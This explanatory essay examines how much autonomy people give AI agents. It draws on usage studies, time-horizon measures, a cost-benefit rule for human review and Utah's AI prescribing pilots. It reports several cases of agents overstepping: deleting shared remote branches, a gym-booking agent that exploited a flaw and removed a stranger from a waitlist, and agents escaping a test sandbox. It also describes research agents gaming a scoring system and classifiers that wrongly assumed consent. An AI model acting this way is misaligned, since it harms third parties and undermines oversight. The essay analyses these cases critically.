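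When a person and a model both check an agent's actions, it matters whether the person can overrule the model's blocks. Suppose the model flags 83 percent of overreaching actions and the person refuses 54 percent of those flagged, as in Yan's experiment. If the person decides about every flagged action, the pair stops only 45 percent of overreach. If the model's blocks stand, and a person who would catch 60 percent of overreach also reviews what the model lets through, the pair stops about 93 percent, provided their mistakes are independent. The person must then answer a prompt for every action the model allows, so this second arrangement suits a few actions, such as putting new prices on the live site, better than a whole day's work.

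## How much latitude do people give agents in practice?

Nobody can carefully check everything an agent does, so users have to choose how much it may do between checks. Companies that sell agents can see these choices in their own records. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic can see these calls only as single actions, because it can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same job.

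### How long an agent works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work on a message until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

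It fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users brought different work and that others went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks.

Turn length is only a rough measure of latitude. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that splits the job among several helpers. Many turns are also short because the job is small. A spelling correction might take 20 seconds even when the user hasn't limited the agent's freedom.

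### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. If interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session rises from 19 to 31 percent.

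Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91 percent of turns that nobody interrupted, or whether the interruptions caught the important errors.

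The rise in automatic approval may also be weaker evidence of growing trust than it seems. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it.

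Both figures also predate a change in the product. Interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode, so new users give the agent more latitude by default than most new users did then.

### When the agent asks

The agent can also limit its own latitude by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

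| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
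| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

When an agent offers a choice of approaches, it hands back a decision that the user had left open. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for a discount for returning customers, and the agent asks whether it should apply to items already on sale. The owner can then make a decision they might not have known existed. But the agent chooses which questions to raise, and these figures don't include the ones it never thinks to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

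### What customers' agents do

Claude read each of the million tool calls with its surrounding text and judged what kind of action it was. About 80 percent seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

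The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages reads a lot of human text that isn't meant to direct it. Being "involved" also requires less than being in the loop. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real.

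People were less involved in harder work. Claude identified human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of calls on complex ones. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows.

These percentages are shares of actions, not of jobs. At 0.8 percent, one action in 125 is irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the chance would be near zero for an agent that edits files and much higher for one that answers customers.

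### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined decisions rather than approvals in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change and what code to write), and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

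Each user message led to about 10 agent actions on average. The number fell to about 8 when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when the agent made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

The model also rated how well each user knew the subject of the task, on five levels from novice to expert. This is different from experience with agents. An accountant who has never programmed but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that task.

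| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per message | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent wrote per message | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions that ran into trouble but still verifiably succeeded | 4% | 15% |

People who know more about a task get more work out of each instruction, perhaps because they specify the task better, but much of the difference comes from the kind of work they do. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the model and the month, Anthropic found that each additional level of expertise came with 9 percent more actions per instruction. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41 percent more, compared with 140 percent before the adjustment.

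Most of the gain in success came between the novice and intermediate levels. Novices verifiably got what they wanted in 15 percent of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28 to 33 percent. The expertise ratings may exaggerate this effect. They were based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made the user look more expert. The study also left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which are a substantial share of use and probably give agents the most latitude.

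### Evidence from other developers

There is less evidence about approvals for agents used outside programming. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Their data cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries between July and October 2025. Personal use made up 55 percent of requests to the agent, professional use 30 percent and education 16 percent. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9 percent. Over time, people moved from travel and entertainment towards productivity, learning and careers.

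The researchers counted what people asked for but didn't measure how closely they supervised the agent. Comet gives users few chances to approve its actions. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, Comet proceeds on its own once started, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. So two people who trust their agents equally may give them different amounts of latitude because they use different products.

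OpenAI's records show people handing over larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, had a model read requests to Codex and estimate how long each would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users made at least one request that month estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. These figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

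Running several agents at once also gives them latitude, since nobody can follow them all closely. During one week in June 2026, most OpenAI staff did this, but about two thirds of users outside the company did not. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that research on usage covers mostly American platforms and that there is little evidence about which environments agents can reach.

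### How long a task can a model complete?

Researchers need a measure of what agents can do before they can say whether people give them too little or too much latitude. The best-known measure is the **time horizon**, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half of the time.

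METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a skilled person. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model completes 50 percent of 12-hour tasks, 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

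| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

All but the last of these values come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20, 2026, update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

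The higher values are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was, and the estimate of 12 hours came with a range from 5 to 66. METR added much longer tasks in the November update. The human task times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human task times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

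A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

**A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, not how long it runs alone.** A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person five hours in minutes, or run for a day on a task it never completes. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes, but warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

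The comparison could be misleading because agents may finish tasks much faster than people do. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), another Perplexity study, estimated that tasks which took people 269 minutes with a search assistant took 36 minutes with an agent called Computer. At that ratio, a five-hour task would take 40 minutes. The tasks and products are different, but a 42-minute turn could already be close to the most that the model could handle.

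### Can agents handle more than people give them?

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims. All three companies sell AI products and gain if people delegate more, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

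Part of Anthropic's case is that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly. If capability alone set that length, it would probably have jumped with each new model. But a smooth rise could also come from a changing mix of users, or from a product that improves daily. The longest turns later got shorter even though no model had become less capable, which shows that such factors matter but not that users were holding the models back.

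The company also found that Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are consistent with an overhang, but equally consistent with people intervening less because the agent needed less help, in which case latitude would have kept up with capability.

Real work is also harder than the tasks used to measure the time horizon. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks had answers a computer could score, involved no other agents and rarely penalized mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents had a 46 percent success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent on those that would take four to eight hours. Benchmarks by then suggested a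 50 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person about a week.

Many users need a higher success rate than that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam estimates that the benchmark figures are 41 and 33 times higher, but extrapolated them from another index, which may explain some of the gap.

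The gap is widest where success is hard to check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

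People may also delegate little because small tasks aren't worth handing over. In a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Perplexity researchers described agents as having a high fixed cost per task and a low cost for each further step. Suppose a task would take a person t minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result take b minutes. If the person has to do the work by hand whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time only if

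pt > b

A five-minute task that an agent completes successfully 90 percent of the time is worth delegating only if explaining it and checking the result take less than four and a half minutes. A five-hour task with a 50 percent success rate is worth delegating if explaining and checking take less than two and a half hours. An even chance of success can therefore justify letting an agent work alone for a long time, but it doesn't justify using the result unchecked. People who claim there is an overhang often fail to distinguish between the two.

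Some users don't know what they could delegate. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents. Most were impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match people's expectations, and the agents were poor at monitoring their own work. Better explanations could correct the expectations, but fixing the poor monitoring would require better agents.

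The most direct test of an overhang would give similar people the same tasks and vary only how much the agent may do alone. The Perplexity comparison comes closest, because it matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search assistant, and its users' rate of dissatisfaction per request was 55 percent lower. Their later messages shifted towards checking and extending the work. This suggests that some people do better when they hand over more. But Computer was a newer, paid product, and three of the four researchers worked for the company that sells it, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

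Agents are most likely to be ready for more latitude than they get in work that people can check quickly and undo, such as programming, which is still their most common use. There is much less reason to think they are ready for more in work that calls for judgement, and how rarely people step in to approve or interrupt their actions can't show that they are.

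## How should the amount of direction be set for a given task?

Most jobs include a few irreversible steps alongside work that is easy to check and undo. A person with limited time therefore has to decide which steps to review and how thoroughly.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a step is bad, d the chance that the reviewer catches a bad step, and L the loss that nobody can undo, including the cost of any repair. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, a bad step gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − d)L. The review prevents the difference, and it pays if

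p × d × L > c

where c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose 0.5 percent of an agent's steps are bad and the reviewer catches 60 percent of them. Reviewing a step then saves an average of $0.15 if a bad step would lose $50, and $60 if it would lose $20,000. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a step is worth up to nine seconds of review in the first case and up to an hour in the second. The participants in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each action, which is reasonable for a $50 mistake but far too little for a $20,000 one.

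Reviewers also refuse some good steps. If they refuse 5 percent of good steps and each refusal wastes $2 of work, the average cost is about $0.10 per review, which uses up most of the $0.15.

People rarely have time for every worthwhile review. Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for 100 steps. Spending one minute on each step might catch 30 percent of the bad steps, and so prevent 30 percent of the expected loss. Spending ten minutes on each of the ten riskiest steps might catch 80 percent of the bad steps among them. If those ten account for 70 percent of the expected loss, the reviewer prevents 56 percent of the total, even though the other 90 steps get no review.

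This works only if the risk is concentrated and the reviewer can tell where. The ten steps must account for more than 37.5 percent of the expected loss for the second method to do better. If all 100 steps were equally risky, it would prevent only 8 percent of it. Deleting, paying, publishing and sending are good candidates for review because their effects are hard to reverse. Checking a few of the other steps at random would help show whether the reviewer has ranked the risks correctly.

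### Where the calculation misleads

**Nobody knows p exactly.** If an agent completes n steps with no bad ones, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 100 good steps, p could therefore still be 3 percent, and reviewing a $20,000 step could be worth $360 instead of $60. A new model, tool or kind of task makes the old record less relevant.

Errors can also be correlated. Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of bad steps together miss 16 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 40 percent if they have the same blind spots, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Copies of one agent can also share a flaw, so a hundred companies using it might each lose $20,000 on the same day. The expected loss is the same as if the failures came years apart, but an insurer or a repair team may be unable to handle them all at once.

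Harm can build up through steps that each look too small to review. If a shop's agent lowers a price by 1 percent fifty times, the price falls by 39 percent. The shop needs a limit on the total change, such as requiring approval for further cuts once the price is 10 percent below where it started.

### What changes the answer

Making an action reversible can reduce the need for review more than improving the reviewer does. Suppose there is a 0.3 percent chance that a command would wipe data worth $20,000 and that a review would stop it. The review is then worth $60. If someone could restore the data from a backup for $50, the review is worth only $0.15. But the backup helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody does, the expected loss from a bad command is $2,045 and the review is worth about $6.

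The right amount of direction also depends on how easily people can check the work. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) argues that rewriting a payment system can justify more autonomy than writing documentation. The payment system might have strong tests and a clean way to restore the old version, while the documentation might have no agreed source to check it against. Automatic tests leave fewer errors for a person to find. If they catch 90 percent of bad steps, p falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, and the value of human review falls from $60 to $6. That value falls further if people tend to miss the same errors as the tests.

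A vague goal raises p, because the agent has more ways to do something the user didn't want. Osmani recommends letting an agent pursue a goal alone only if software can measure when it has finished. Getting a web page to become usable within one second meets that condition, but improving "user experience in general" doesn't. He also advises stating how much time and money the agent may spend and when it should ask a person.

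Delay can add to the cost of a review. An agent that asks for approval at 11 p.m. may wait ten hours for an answer. If each hour of delay costs $20, the wait costs $200, more than the $60 the review is worth. The agent could instead continue with other work and leave the risky step until morning. Some actions, such as stopping a cyberattack, may not be able to wait, so people have to set the agent's limits in advance.

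A limit enforced by software outside the model can make an action impossible, whereas an instruction only makes it less likely. If an agent's password doesn't allow it to delete shared files, it can't use that password to delete them, however badly it misreads a request. These limits take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users of an isolated workspace have to configure each new capability, and that jobs needing network access break the isolation. The limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as SBS News reported in *'Literally terrifying'*.

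### Two agents that went too far

Programmers keep separate versions of a program in branches, some on their own computers (local) and some on a server they share with colleagues (remote). In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

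Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the user meant only local branches, and that deleting the remote ones would cost colleagues $500 in lost work. Asking the user first would have avoided an expected loss of $150, and the user could have answered in a few seconds.

An automatic reviewer may not settle how much direction a task needs. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its classifier let a dangerous action through, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

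In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian man asked his agent, OpenClaw, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent found the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this flaw by removing the person at the top of the list, which moved the man from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't. The agent had also found a way to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

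The man had asked whether something was possible, and the agent treated the question as permission to do it. The Indian Express points out that he hadn't authorised the agent to get a place by any means necessary. Anthropic's classifier has a rule that requests like "can we fix this?" count as questions, not instructions.

ASD (2026), the Australian intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when those actions could affect other users. The second recommendation is more useful here. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so the first would have allowed it, but requiring approval before the agent changed anyone else's booking would have prevented the harm.

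People are also likely to set L too low when they apply the review rule, because L has to include losses to other people and users have less reason to count those than their own. In this case, the man lost little from the mistake, so reviewing the agent's actions would have seemed worthless if he had counted only his own losses. The person who lost a place had no say in how closely he supervised the agent.

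### Utah's prescribing pilot

A review also gives evidence about p, which the rule leaves out. Utah designed a medical trial around this benefit. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Its software scores a patient's acne from images of the face, takes account of their medical history and chooses from a short list of treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list contains eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and that review becomes lighter in three stages:

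1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the software sends the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards, once a week.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10 percent.

HealthDay describes the last check as monthly, while Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that it would be weekly. The stages are much more likely to detect common faults than rare ones. If a share q of prescriptions has a certain fault, the chance that at least one of n reviewed prescriptions has it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table assumes one prescription per patient, a random sample in the last stage, and physicians who always recognise the fault.

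| How common the fault is | First 100, all reviewed | Next 400, all reviewed | Next 1,000, with 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 10% |

The first and last stages have the same chance of revealing a fault, but only the first can stop the prescription from reaching the patient. In the second stage, a patient may use the wrong medicine for several days before anyone looks. In the last stage, each faulty prescription has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample, so on average nine patients receive faulty prescriptions before a physician sees one. If physicians recognised only 60 percent of the faults they saw, an average of about 16 patients would receive faulty prescriptions before a physician recognised one.

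Nolla must meet two conditions to move to the next stage, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 percent of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should go straight to a physician.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, is an example of such agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the recommendations weren't necessarily wrong. But if no one had reviewed them, the software would have granted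 about one in 15 of all requests without information that a physician wanted.

If Nolla's software had a true agreement rate of 91 percent, it would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching 95 percent on the first 100 prescriptions by luck. How strict the second condition is depends on how many hard stops occur. If 5 patients in every 100 have one, software that missed a fifth of hard stops would still catch all five in the first 100 patients about a third of the time. Its chance of catching all 25 in the first 500 patients would be only 0.4 percent. The second stage therefore gives much better evidence about rare, dangerous cases, but patients are exposed to the errors while the evidence accumulates.

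Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to reveal quite rare faults, provided the test cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

The lighter review in the last stage is easier to justify because the drugs usually do little harm. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Limiting the list of drugs and letting patients message a physician at any time may protect people more than reviewing a sample does. But Nolla is also exploring birth control, where mistakes could be more serious, so a good record with acne creams wouldn't justify the same light review.

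Software updates raise a similar problem. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted in TechTarget on the Doctronic pilot, warns that companies may be able to change an accepted system significantly without the scrutiny it first received. The evidence from the first 500 patients comes from the version that treated them and may not hold for a later one. A cautious regulator would therefore make the company return to an earlier stage after a major update.

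### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Staged review assumes that enough evidence can justify removing people from individual decisions. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face reject that step in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They favour partly autonomous agents over fully autonomous ones, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

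By the review rule, their argument is strongest when the possible harm is very large. Suppose an action could cause $1 billion of irreversible harm, and a review that catches 60 percent of bad actions costs $60. Skipping the review makes sense only if p, the chance that the action is bad, is below 1 in 10 million. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million trials without a failure, in conditions like those in which the disaster could happen. For harm on that scale, a good record over a few thousand tasks is weak evidence that an agent no longer needs supervision.

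Human control has drawbacks too, because people miss errors and can be too slow to act, as with an airbag. These drawbacks are a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but they don't refute Mitchell and colleagues' narrower position, because a system can act without approval and still stay within limits set by people. An airbag can't write itself a new program, and an agent that writes code can be kept inside a workspace it can't leave.

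Keeping humans involved also means some people go without a service. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. A patient who can't afford a dermatologist may be better off with software that is slightly less accurate. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says AI that practises medicine alone must meet the same very high standards as people, and he doubts that it can, according to HealthDay. Results from the pilots could settle part of this disagreement, but not how much risk patients should bear in exchange for cheaper care.

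The hardest objection to answer comes from the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If one company refuses to build such agents, another can build them anyway. Suppose reviewing an action costs a company $2 and prevents $5 of expected losses, $1 to the company and $4 to other people. The review saves $3 overall but leaves the company $1 worse off, so a rival that skips it can charge less.

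This explains why restraint by one company may not last, but it doesn't show that fully autonomous agents are safe or that governments can't restrain all companies together. In this example, a law that made companies pay for more than a quarter of the losses they cause to others would make the review profitable. Utah has taken a step in that direction with its contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its software causes. Liability works less well when the harm exceeds the company's assets or can't be traced to one agent, and in those cases a common limit on what agents may do is a better remedy.

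Customers may also want agents with less autonomy than companies could offer. The Indian Express cites research in which people were more willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy, because too little made an agent seem less useful and too much reduced their sense of control. But Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor who co-wrote the guide that cites this research, expects many people to start using agents through features that companies add to familiar products. If those features are on by default, people may delegate more than they would have chosen to.

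## How far does AI development itself run without human direction?

The companies that build agents also use them to develop the next generation of models. **Recursive self-improvement** would begin if an AI system could design and build its own successor without people, and each successor could do the same. Nobody has built such a system, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company delegates a growing share of development to its own model, Claude. OpenAI has published similar figures.

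### Who does each stage

To make a model, developers choose problems, design experiments, write code, run it, judge the results and decide whether to release the model. Agents have taken over more of the middle of this process than of either end.

| Stage | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Very little high-level planning | Set the priorities |
| Designing experiments | Propose and plan experiments on a given problem | Suggest directions and redirect the agents |
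| Writing code | Most of it | Set the goal and review the code |
| Running it | Start experiments, trace faults and fix them | Step in when an agent gets stuck |
| Judging results | Analyse data and look for bugs | Decide which results to trust and pursue |
| Release | No reported part in the decision | Decide |

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

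Agents also help keep experiments running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. The company estimates this would normally have taken two or three days.

Anthropic later tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Leading is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so a person still sets the goal. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

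OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation logged 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work. In June, agents were still logging less work than people. The measure counts running time, whether or not the agents produce anything useful, so four agents working in parallel for two hours add up to a full day.

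Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Google also uses in training its own models, is a narrower case because people still write the function that scores the programs it generates.

### Research with a fixed score

Agents do best when somebody has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that real training runs 52 times faster.

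Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

(method's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

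If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the strong model gets 80 percent after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97 percent. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

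The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system without limit. This inflates the best score, because some attempts score well by luck. If 100 equally good attempts vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will score about 5 points above the average.

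Some agents exploited the scoring system more directly. They changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted all their answers and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a programming version of the task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

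Anthropic says in its summary that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that setting the direction was their only meaningful role. That role mattered, because agents that each started with a different research direction improved faster as a group and reached a higher final score than agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few similar ideas. But more detailed direction hurt performance in early trials. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing couldn't try a small experiment before committing to a large one, so they did worse than agents that chose their own steps.

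The results only partly carried over to new settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly, and that the idea itself may still be sound.

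Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. People again chose the tests, a step that Wen and colleagues expect to limit automated safety research.

### Choosing what to try next

A researcher with no fixed score to improve has to decide which idea is worth pursuing. To test this judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

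Anthropic had picked those moments because the human choice was weak. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If a share w of a researcher's decisions are weak, and the same rates hold, the model's suggestion is better in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if more than 68 percent of the researcher's decisions are weak. If one in five is weak, the model does better 29 percent of the time.

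Hindsight may distort both figures, because the judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's step. That step had failed in the detour cases and worked in the strong-choice cases, and nobody had tried the model's alternatives to the detours. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence because all the models were tested on the same moments.

### How much faster development has become

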